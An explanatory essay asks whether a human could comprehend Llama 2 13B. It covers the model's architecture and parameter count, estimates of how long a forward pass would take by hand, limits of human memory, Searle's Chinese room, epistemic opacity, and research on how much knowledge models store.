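# Can a human comprehend a 13-billion-parameter language model?

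## What a 13-billion-parameter model is and what comprehending it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. These start as random values, and an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous amount of text, until the predictions become good. After that the parameters stay fixed. Anyone who has the model's file can copy it, run it and read any number in it, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation" (Quanta Magazine, *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*), and nobody can fully explain how such a model arrives at its answers.

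Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Whether a human could ever comprehend a whole model depends partly on its size and complexity. It also depends, more than people tend to notice, on what "comprehend" means.

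### The specimen: Llama 2 13B

Meta released Llama 2 13B in July 2023 and published its parameters, so it is a good example to study. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. Llama 2 has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Common words have their own tokens, and rarer words break into pieces. Numbers always break into single digits, so "2026" becomes 2, 0, 2 and 6.

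Llama 2 took most of its architecture from its predecessor. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists 40 layers, 40 attention heads per layer and a width of 5,120 for the predecessor's 13-billion-parameter version. A user's copy of the Llama 2 settings on Hugging Face, *Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json*, has the same three figures and adds an MLP width of 13,824. A forward pass shows what these figures measure. It is all the arithmetic that turns an input into a prediction of the next token.

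The program begins the pass by looking up each input token in a table that has a row of 5,120 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its starting state. The program then computes new numbers, which researchers call activations. Unlike the parameters, activations change with each input.

The states then go through the 40 layers in order. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part, and each part computes a list of 5,120 numbers for every token and adds it to that token's state. After the last layer, each state is the sum of its original row and 80 of these lists.

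Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the input "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too", the last token's starting state reflects only the word "too", so a sensible prediction requires information from earlier tokens. Each head multiplies every token's state by trained matrices to get three lists of 128 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To compare the current token with an earlier one, the head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and sums the products into a score. A standard formula turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the head uses these fractions as weights to average the values. If the fraction for "trophy" is 0.9, the result is mostly the value list of "trophy". The 40 heads produce 40 × 128 = 5,120 numbers, and one more matrix mixes these into the list that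 the layer adds to the state.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each token position separately. Two matrices each expand the 5,120 numbers to 13,824. The layer applies a function to one of the expanded lists that maps strongly negative values to nearly zero, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to shrink the product back to 5,120. Each of the 13,824 intermediate entries is a neuron. Their number comes from a rule of thumb. Touvron and colleagues set the MLP width of the first LLaMA at two thirds of four times the model width, which here gives 13,653, and Meta's code, as Mintlify's *Transformer Architecture* reproduces it, rounds this up to the next multiple of 256.

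After the last layer, the program multiplies the final token's state by a second vocabulary table to get 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. No step in the whole computation is harder than multiplication, addition, a square root or an exponential.

### Counting the parameters

The description above gives enough detail to count the whole model's parameters. The attention part of each layer has four matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, for queries, keys, values and the final mixing. (In the larger Llama 2 models, several heads share their keys and values, which makes two of the matrices smaller, but the 13B model doesn't do this.) The MLP part has three matrices of 5,120 by 13,824, consistent with Raschka's general count for this MLP design. The model also rescales each state before every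 attention and MLP part, and once more at the end, with 5,120 trained factors each time. Fixed rotations of the queries and keys encode word order and add no parameters.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 40 × 4 × 5,120² | 4,194,304,000 |
| MLP layers | 40 × 3 × 5,120 × 13,824 | 8,493,465,600 |
| Two vocabulary tables | 2 × 32,000 × 5,120 | 327,680,000 |
| Rescaling factors | 81 × 5,120 | 414,720 |
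| Total | | 13,015,864,320 |

The "13B" in the name stands for about 13.02 billion parameters, roughly two thirds of which are in the MLP layers. At two bytes per parameter, the file takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

Llama 2 13B is a small model today. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that V4 Pro, its open model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 123 times as many, though it uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. The smaller V4 Flash has 285 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token, about as many as the whole of Llama 2 13B. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* names Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the largest open model so far. Llama 2 13B is also weak by current standards. Epoch AI's *Llama 2-13B* ranks the chat version 228th of 264 models on a combined index of capabilities.

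### What researchers look for inside

The model has 552,960 neurons (13,824 in each of 40 layers). Explaining them one by one is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, and conclude that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components.

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activations, which may involve thousands of neurons, that stands for something a person can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is a surname". This is only a working definition, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal one.

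The leading hypothesis about why neurons have several meanings is superposition, which holds that the model stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a state of two numbers, drawn as an arrow on a flat page, can store three features if each feature is assigned its own arrow, spaced 120 degrees apart. A feature is detected by measuring how far the current state points along that feature's arrow. If only feature A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. But if all three are present, the arrows cancel and the state is zero, just as it is when none are present. The scheme therefore works only when few features occur at the same time. In 5,120 dimensions there is room for vastly more arrows that barely interfere, and most features of text (Portuguese, chess notation, legal boilerplate) are absent most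 of the time. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is actually true or merely useful.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour, such as retrieving the right name from earlier in a sentence. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation: they replace a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and check whether the behaviour survives. If the behaviour collapses, it depended on that component, but a component can matter a good deal even when the behaviour survives its removal. Quanta Magazine describes models in which several separate clusters of components do the same job, and others in which the remaining parts changed to take over the function of a part that researchers had switched off.

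### Grokking, in two meanings

People who want more than piecemeal findings sometimes ask whether a human could "grok" a language model. Robert Heinlein coined the word in his 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It is a Martian verb that literally means "to drink", and the Martians use it for understanding something so thoroughly that it becomes part of them. Programmers adopted it to mean intuitive familiarity with something like a programming language or a piece of code.

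"Grokking" has a separate meaning in machine learning, where the network does it. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses the word to describe how a tiny network, long after it has fitted its training examples, abruptly switches from memorising them to answering new ones correctly. Researchers first noticed this in 2021. A network that had grokked its task in this sense became one of the best candidates for a network that humans have grokked in Heinlein's sense.

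### Six senses of comprehension

Whether a human can comprehend Llama 2 13B depends on what "comprehend" means. People use the word for at least six different achievements, and someone can manage one without the others.

A person might comprehend the model in the sense of being able to carry out its computation. This requires only the list of steps, the parameters and a great deal of time. The person need not know what any of the numbers stand for, or even that the output is text.

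Memorizing the model is different from comprehending it. Reading every parameter once, at one per second without sleep, would take about 412 years, so no human will do it. This probably doesn't matter much, because a person who somehow knew all 13 billion numbers by heart would still need an explanation of them.

Comprehending a model could also mean being able to predict its output, which researchers call simulatability. Nearly anyone can guess how a competent model continues "The capital of France is" without knowing how the model works inside. A more demanding version requires correct predictions on arbitrary inputs, including strange ones, and perhaps predictions of the probabilities as well as the most likely token. There is some reason to think humans would be bad at this. Sharkey and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter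 model of 2020, outperformed people at predicting the next token of a text. This evidence is indirect, because the people were predicting text rather than another model's output.

Someone may also know how the model was made: the architecture, the training data, the objective and the rule for updating the parameters. A few people at Meta know this. It explains a lot about why the model does some things well, but not the mechanisms by which it does them. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares someone in this position to a gardener who has grown a tomato from seed, watering it and weeding around it, and still has no idea how the plant works.

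Most interpretability researchers want a tested account of the algorithm that the model runs, because an untested account can fit the outputs and still be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The account "it recognises the shape of a fish" would fit such a model's outputs on many photographs, but would fail on a fish in open water. An account is faithful when it matches the model's internal computation as well as its outputs, and researchers check this by intervening on the model's internals, using ablation and other methods. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as better control. Allowing other practical goals makes the standard much easier to meet, since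 a researcher with a fragmentary account could meet it by using that account to change one behaviour reliably.

Finally, a person might be able to answer any question about the model, given time and tools. Engineers comprehend large software systems in roughly this way. None of them has the whole program in mind, but each can find out why it did what it did. Because they can use notes, colleagues and software, they need to hold much less in their heads than Heinlein's word requires. Still, this sense is the most demanding of the six in scope, because some questions concern every possible input, such as whether any text would make the model recommend a particular poison. Llama 2 accepts up to 4,096 tokens at a time, and the number of different inputs of that length is 32,000 to the power of 4,096, which has more than 18,000 digits. Running the model on examples can find such a text if one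 exists, but it can't show that none does. Showing that would require an argument from the model's structure.

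## Computing one token by hand

Someone computing Llama 2 13B's forward pass with pencil and paper would spend nearly all of the time multiplying numbers by parameters and adding each product to a running total. Each entry in the attention matrices, the MLP matrices and the final vocabulary table requires one of these multiply-and-add steps per token. The first vocabulary table requires none, because the person only copies out a row. One token therefore takes about 12.85 billion steps, or 407 years at one step per second, day and night.

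| Result | Steps | Time at one step a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One entry of one query | 5,120 | 85 minutes |
| One head's whole query | 655,360 | 7.6 days |
| The attention matrices of one layer | 104,857,600 | 3.3 years |
| The MLP matrices of one layer | 212,336,640 | 6.7 years |
| All 40 layers | 12,687,769,600 | 402 years |
| The scores for the 32,000 possible next tokens | 163,840,000 | 5.2 years |
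| The whole pass | 12,851,609,600 | 407 years |

Each layer takes ten years. After two centuries, the person has finished half of the model's layers and has only a list of 5,120 numbers for the current token.

One step a second is also optimistic. A 16-bit parameter carries about three significant digits, and most people need much longer than a second to multiply two three-digit numbers. At 30 seconds a step, the pass would take about 12,200 years. The table leaves out some smaller calculations, such as the exponential that each of the 552,960 neurons requires.

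The 407-year estimate also applies only if someone has already processed the earlier tokens. To predict the word after "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too", the person needs the keys and values of every earlier token in every layer, which requires working through almost the whole model for each of those tokens. The sentence has 12 words and at least as many tokens, so the first predicted token takes more than 4,700 years. After that, the person can reuse the saved keys and values (409,600 numbers per token), so each further token takes only a little over 407 years. Longer texts take more time per token. With the full 4,096 tokens in the context, comparing queries with keys and averaging the values adds about 53 years per token.

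No individual could live long enough to compute one token by hand, but a large team could share the work, because most of the steps in a matrix multiplication don't depend on one another. If 100,000 people worked around the clock at 30 seconds a step, they would finish one token in about 45 days.

A person who computes a token by hand might still get it wrong. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack and colleagues (2019) had about 1,000 people each calculate the outputs of three small models by hand: a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions), a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula converts into a probability) and a small neural network. The models came in random order, each on a different dataset. Participants then worked out what the same model would produce after a change to the input. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose,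 and people did better on decision trees and logistic regressions than on neural networks. Because of a fault in the survey, the researchers lacked answers for two of the eight inputs to one decision tree, but that gap is too small to explain the pattern.

These models were tiny compared with Llama 2, and the participants were online workers with little reason to check their arithmetic. A careful team would do every step twice and compare the results. But even if one step in 10,000 went wrong, a single pass would contain 1.3 million errors. Many of these would do no harm, since people often round a model's parameters to far fewer than 16 bits and still get sensible text, but a misplaced decimal point at a sensitive step could change the answer.

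### How much a person can hold

In "The new biologists", part of MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), Will Douglas Heaven writes that a model of 200 billion parameters printed in 14-point type would fill 46 square miles of paper, roughly enough to cover San Francisco. At the same density, Llama 2 13B would cover about 3 square miles, a little more than twice the area of Central Park in New York. Each letter-size page would hold about 100 parameters, so the model would need some 130 million pages, which would make a stack about 13 kilometres high.

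Dan Mossing, a research scientist at OpenAI, told Heaven that "you can never really fully grasp it in a human brain". If grasping a model means holding its numbers in mind, he is obviously right. Psychologists' estimates of human memory roughly indicate how far short a person would fall.

Working memory keeps a few things available while a person thinks. The best-known figure for its capacity is seven items, from a 1956 paper by George Miller. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and partly as a rhetorical device, and that the real limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is a group of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else is in mind. Cowan's example is the string "fbicbsibmirs", which has twelve letters, far too many to hold separately. A reader who spots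 FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

The limit of four appears only when people can't form bigger chunks. To prevent chunking, experimenters may flash up a large array of items too briefly for anyone to rehearse them, or make participants repeat a word aloud while they watch. The figure is still disputed. Cowan himself lists seven opposing views, including that time limits short-term memory, that different kinds of material have separate limits, and that the limit depends entirely on the task. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes a more recent disagreement between the "slots" theory, in which a person stores about four items precisely and loses the rest, and the "resource" theory, in which a person can store any number of items but each addition makes all of them less precise. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that even psychologists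 who agree that attention sets the limit disagree about how to measure it.

The choice between four and seven hardly matters for a language model, because one token's state has 5,120 entries. The definition of a chunk matters much more. Nobody has associations with a parameter such as −0.0131, so every parameter is at least one chunk. But if a researcher established that a certain attention head copies names from earlier in the text, "the head that copies names" would be a single chunk standing for that head's 2.6 million parameters. Working memory therefore rules out comprehending the model as a list of numbers, but it does not rule out comprehending the model through its parts, if those parts have accurate, short descriptions.

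Long-term memory is far bigger. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much information a normal adult retains from experience. Some of his estimates used measured rates at which people take in and lose information. Others were based on how much a person must have stored to perform as well as people do. In one case, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and how many bits each word required. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) His estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

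Llama 2 13B takes up 208 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. If Landauer is right that human memory holds about a billion bits, a person who could forget everything else and use the space with perfect efficiency would have room for about 62 million parameters, a fifth of one layer.

Landauer's figure is contentious, and Hunter published a response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Other researchers have estimated memory capacity by counting synapses, the connections between brain cells. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives a range of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. At one bit per synapse, the file would fit between 48 and 4,800 times. Merkle prefers Landauer's approach because the brain is highly redundant, so a large number of synapses may not all add capacity. Landauer's method also differs from synapse counting in that it estimates what people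 actually retain. He speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than its stored information needs.

Even with enough room to store them, a person would have trouble taking in the numbers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather about a billion bits per second. For example, a fast typist at 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so it includes which key the typist presses but not how hard.

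Taking in Llama 2's file at 10 bits per second would take 660 years. Someone who did nothing else for 16 hours a day over an 80-year life would get through 8 percent of it. Competitive memorisers seem to work at a similar pace. According to *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum post, Andrea Muzii memorised a 630-digit number within five minutes, which is about 7 bits per second. The post treats this as evidence that working memory holds some 2,000 bits, which seems doubtful because five minutes is plenty of time to tie digits to things already in long-term memory, and Cowan's conditions exclude this. The feat still gives a rate of memorisation, and at that rate the file would take about 950 years, without sleep or forgetting.

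Comparing bits in a brain with bits in a file leaves a lot out. The 208 billion bits measure the file's size, which coarser rounding would shrink considerably. The knowledge a model stores comes to far fewer than 16 bits per parameter. Landauer's billion bits measure what people can show they remember, and someone who remembers the plot of a novel hasn't stored its letters. The 10 bits per second are a typical order of magnitude across different tasks, and they count only choices that affect an outcome, so a mathematician who thinks silently for an hour and then writes one line scores almost nothing for that hour.

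Storage size is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A file with the first trillion digits of π would take up about 415 gigabytes, 16 times as much as Llama 2 13B, yet a person can fully understand where the digits come from, because a one-line formula generates them all. A 26-gigabyte record of coin tosses couldn't be described in much less than 26 gigabytes. We can't tell from the size of Llama 2's file whether its parameters are more like the digits of π or the coin tosses.

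### Searle's memorised room

Suppose these limits didn't apply, and a person could memorise all 13 billion parameters and do the whole computation mentally. The philosopher John Searle considered a very similar case in his 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He was arguing against the claim that a computer could understand language simply by running the right program.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, follows the instructions and passes other shapes back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle doesn't understand any Chinese, although he does everything a computer running the same program would do. He concluded that running the program isn't enough for the computer to understand Chinese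 either.

One objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and that understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook, the slips and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

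Against this answer, David Cole and others argue that the man's brain would then run a second, virtual mind, which understands Chinese even though the man does not. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett objected in *The Mind's I* (1981) that readers picture someone learning a few pages of rules, and that intuitions about that are worthless for judging a program of realistic size. The arithmetic for Llama 2 supports their point about scale, since a man doing one step a second would take centuries to produce a single word.

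These disputes matter less for whether a human can comprehend a model than they do for Searle's argument, because his critics mostly grant that the man himself doesn't learn Chinese by following the rules. They argue that something else understands it. Anatoly Dneprov's short story "The Game" (1961) makes the same point with people in a stadium who act as the switches and memory cells of a computer. Together they translate a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows.

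Searle concluded that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which doesn't settle whether a person understands Llama 2's program. The man with the memorised rulebook does know the program in one sense, since he can recite all of it. But suppose the model continues the sentence about the trophy with "big", and someone asks him why it produced "big" rather than "small". He can list 12.85 billion multiplications that led to a higher score for "big". Until somebody finds the pattern in those multiplications, the list doesn't explain how the model linked "it" to the trophy, or show whether it did.

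The man could look for the pattern himself by changing a number, redoing the pass and seeing what happens, as researchers do when they ablate a component. After enough practice he might begin to notice regularities without trying. But any comprehension he gained this way would come from the analysis, and anyone with a copy of the file can do the same analysis on a computer.

### Predicting what the model will write

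A person who finished the calculation would know the model's output exactly. Predicting the output is a separate achievement only if the person does it faster, without working through every step. Experiments suggest that this is difficult even with much simpler models.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used linear models that predict apartment prices. A linear model multiplies each feature, such as square footage or number of bathrooms, by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Some participants saw a model with only those two features, and others saw one with eight. Half saw the coefficients, and half saw the model as a black box. Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the apartments in the experiment, so any difference between the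 groups had to come from how the model looked. After a training phase, the participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment.

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients made the best guesses, but participants who could see coefficients were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake. The researchers, who tested 3,800 people over several experiments, suspected information overload. If they were right, just eight coefficients can distract someone from an error they would otherwise notice, which is a bad sign for a reader of billions. However, the participants were guessing rather than calculating, and had no experience with the model. Somebody who worked with it every day would surely do better.

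No comparable experiment exists for the full output of a large language model, so the best evidence is still indirect and comes from people who predict text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which players guessed each next token in a passage from the web and saw the correct token after every guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same dataset, and even a model with 125 million parameters, about a hundredth of Llama 2 13B's size, beat every player.

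Practice didn't help much. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which takes about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 percent. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the researchers looked only at tokens that are whole words, 62 percent of the total. They couldn't tell whether this was because the odd fragments into which models break words confuse people, or because the filter also removed many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate unusually well.

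Training rewards a model for giving sensible probabilities to all the tokens, rather than for guessing the single most likely one. Researchers measure this with perplexity, where lower is better. A predictor that always gives the correct token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing blindly among 20 options. Perplexity is hard to measure for humans, because no one can write down probabilities for the 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

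Shlegeris and colleagues got around this by asking for comparisons. Their game showed a passage and two candidate tokens, one of them correct, and the player stated how likely each was. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, a person's probability for the correct token y follows from these ratios:

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

Here h(x) is the person's probability for token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a person considers "cat" the correct token, "dog" half as likely, and everything else impossible, the sum is 1 + 0.5, and "cat" gets a probability of two thirds. Asking about every token would take about 50,000 questions per position, so the researchers sampled a few alternative tokens from GPT-2 small and weighted the answers to correct for the probability it gave each one.

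People did worse than GPT-2 large on this measure too. This result is less certain than the one for single guesses, because it comes from only 1,640 comparisons and assumes that all players had the same probabilities in mind. It also assumes that they played optimally, which the researchers call questionable.

GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time and the players 29 percent, so on at least 27 percent of the tokens GPT-3 was right and the player guessed something else. The rate of disagreement is probably higher, because two predictors can also be wrong in different ways. A person who predicts the model's top choice from their own sense of the text will therefore often miss it, even on ordinary web pages. Players who had trained specifically on GPT-3's choices might have done better, but nobody tested that.

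*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the concern that models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge. This is a reasonable criticism of the claim that models are better at prediction itself, but the difference in knowledge also makes it harder for a person to predict the model. If the model completes an obscure footballer's name correctly because it has read about him, a person who has never heard of him will not predict that completion.

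Even someone who understood Llama 2 perfectly could usually predict only the probability of each possible next token, because programs usually pick the token at random according to those probabilities.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls computations that are too long for anyone to follow "epistemically opaque." He was writing about computer simulations, such as climate models, whose results scientists rely on although nobody can check each step. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* and a 2009 article, he defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are those that bear on whether and why the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

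If every multiplication in a forward pass is a relevant element, Llama 2 13B is essentially opaque to humans, because computing one token by hand would take 407 years, longer than anyone lives. The calculation of the trillionth digit of π is opaque in the same sense, yet mathematicians understand it, because they have a proof that the formula is correct and can compare the results of independent programs. Conversely, the man who memorised Llama 2 knows every parameter and can follow every step, so the model wouldn't be opaque to him on this reading, but he still can't explain why it wrote "big".

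The elements that matter seem to be the reasons why the steps lead to a sensible answer, and the memorised parameters don't include those reasons. But if so, we can no longer conclude from the length of the computation that a human can't know the relevant elements, because nobody knows how many such reasons there are or how long it would take to state them.

In "Grounds for Trust" (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give a different response to Humphreys. They accept that simulations are opaque but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the method is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known solutions and measurements, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. This is a good defence of trusting a weather forecast. Similar evidence can justify trusting a language model, at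 least for tasks on which people have tested it thoroughly. The argument doesn't help much with comprehension, because a person can have excellent grounds for relying on a process and no idea how it works.

In "Opacity Thought Through" (2021), Claus Beisbart replies that Humphreys' definition is too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results come about. On this view, researchers can reduce opacity without following every step. For the sentence about the trophy, they would need a correct account of why the model favors "big" that is far shorter than 12.85 billion multiplications. The hand calculation provides no evidence about whether such an account exists.

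## The training program and the function it produces

Llama 2's parameters, like the digits of π, come from a program that a person can understand. Its core fits on a few screens, and students learn it in introductory courses. But someone who understands every line still can't explain why the model continues the sentence about the trophy with "big".

### A training program in 200 lines

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line training program in plain Python. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wanted to simplify a language model as far as he could. The program trains a model with 4,192 parameters on about 32,000 first names, then uses the model to invent new ones. The tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. The model has roughly the same parts as Llama 2, but with one layer instead of 40, four attention heads per layer instead of 40, and states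 of 16 numbers instead of 5,120.

All the parameters start as small random numbers. The program then runs the same four steps 1,000 times, each time on a different name.

Training starts with predictions. For "emma", the model makes five, computing probabilities for the first letter, then for the letter after "e", and so on through the end marker.

The program then measures how wrong the predictions were. The error of one prediction, called its loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and blind guessing among 27 tokens gives 3.3. The program averages the five losses.

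The third step is to work out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This rate is the parameter's gradient. Karpathy illustrates it with the formula L = a × b + a, where a is 2 and b is 3, so L is 8. When a rises slightly, the product a × b rises three times as fast as a, and the second term rises at the same rate as a, so the gradient of a is 3 + 1 = 4. The gradient of b is 2. In a real model, a long chain of operations lies between a parameter and the loss, but the program still multiplies the rates along each path and adds the results.

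Finally, the program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest rule subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, a falls from 2 to 1.96 and b from 3 to 2.98, which lowers L from 8 to about 7.80. Microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares. It uses these averages to adjust each parameter's step.

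The run takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, and the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. Perplexity therefore falls from about 27, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 27 tokens, to about 11. The trained model produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

Companies train large models on trillions of tokens using thousands of chips, then train them further to turn them into chatbots. Karpathy says none of this changes the core algorithm. His larger program nanochat has around 8,000 lines, which include everything needed to train a small chatbot and talk to it, and the training can cost as little as $100, according to Willison's *nanochat*.

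Karpathy writes of microgpt that "the mechanism is fully contained in the 200 lines". This is true of the training procedure and of the arithmetic that uses the trained parameters. But he also points out that if the names in the training data are replaced with a list of cities or Pokémon, the model will learn those patterns instead. The 200 lines stay the same, so they can't contain what makes one trained model write city names and the other write Pokémon names.

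### Compactness as a condition of understanding

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that this gap between the program and the trained network may be permanent. The code that trains an image classifier takes fewer than 100 lines, and researchers understand it and can teach it. They also have every weight of the trained network and can compute anything they like about it. But Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

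Lillicrap and Kording think the difference is compactness. A few pages of code can express a learning rule, and practitioners can use that code to invent variants and solve new problems. They allow that someone might find a way to reason about systems without a compact description, but they believe compactness has so far been necessary for meaningful understanding.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well. People have tried for centuries to distil Go into instructional books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording suggest this is because its rules are "heavy tailed", meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them still has a great deal to gain from the rest. A network that plays Go well has to reflect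 this complexity. They expect a system that does many things at a human level to be even harder to compress.

Lillicrap and Kording also mention the number of possible Go games, perhaps 10^1,600 even if we count only reasonable ones. This is weak evidence that Go has no short rules for playing well. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, the number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get bigger, but a one-line calculation always identifies a winning move if there is one. Better evidence is that so many capable people have looked for such rules in Go without finding them.

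Lillicrap and Kording also argue that a capable network must contain a lot of detail about the world, most of which doesn't follow from anything simpler. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of objects. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from the world, and they conclude that nobody can state it briefly.

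They also say that researchers who succeeded in finding a good language for describing trained networks could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training one. This is a severe test of understanding, since cardiologists understand the heart quite well and can't build one from scratch. But if someone passed it, it would be hard to deny that they understood the network.

Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, which predict a lot about it without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this works for brains, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. Llama 2's neurons aren't interchangeable either, since each has its own parameters, learned in training.

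The balloon argument shows less than it seems to. An encyclopedia contains a huge number of facts that don't follow from one another, but people don't find it mysterious, because anyone who knows the entries are in alphabetical order can look up any of them. If a language model stored its facts in some regular way, a person could understand how it stores and retrieves them without knowing the facts themselves. That person might even pass Lillicrap and Kording's test by writing the retrieval code and filling in the facts from a database. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the model, which does things like working out what "it" refers to, also consists of thousands of special cases.

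Lillicrap and Kording are unsure whether people will eventually understand a trained image network, whether doing so is provably impossible, or whether only a superhuman intelligence will manage it.

### Bits of knowledge per parameter

Since 2019, researchers have measured how much a language model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people because it is hard to count how many bits real facts contain. They drew each birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. They also chose each person's birth city, university, major and employer at random, which brought the total to about 47 bits per person. They could then use a model's accuracy to estimate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

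Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The biographies didn't have to repeat the same wording, and the models could use the facts to answer questions. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

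In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits it took to encode the data with the trained model's help. As they added more data, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no memorised data.

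| Measurement | Bits per parameter | For 13.02 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 26 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 13 billion |
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 47 billion |

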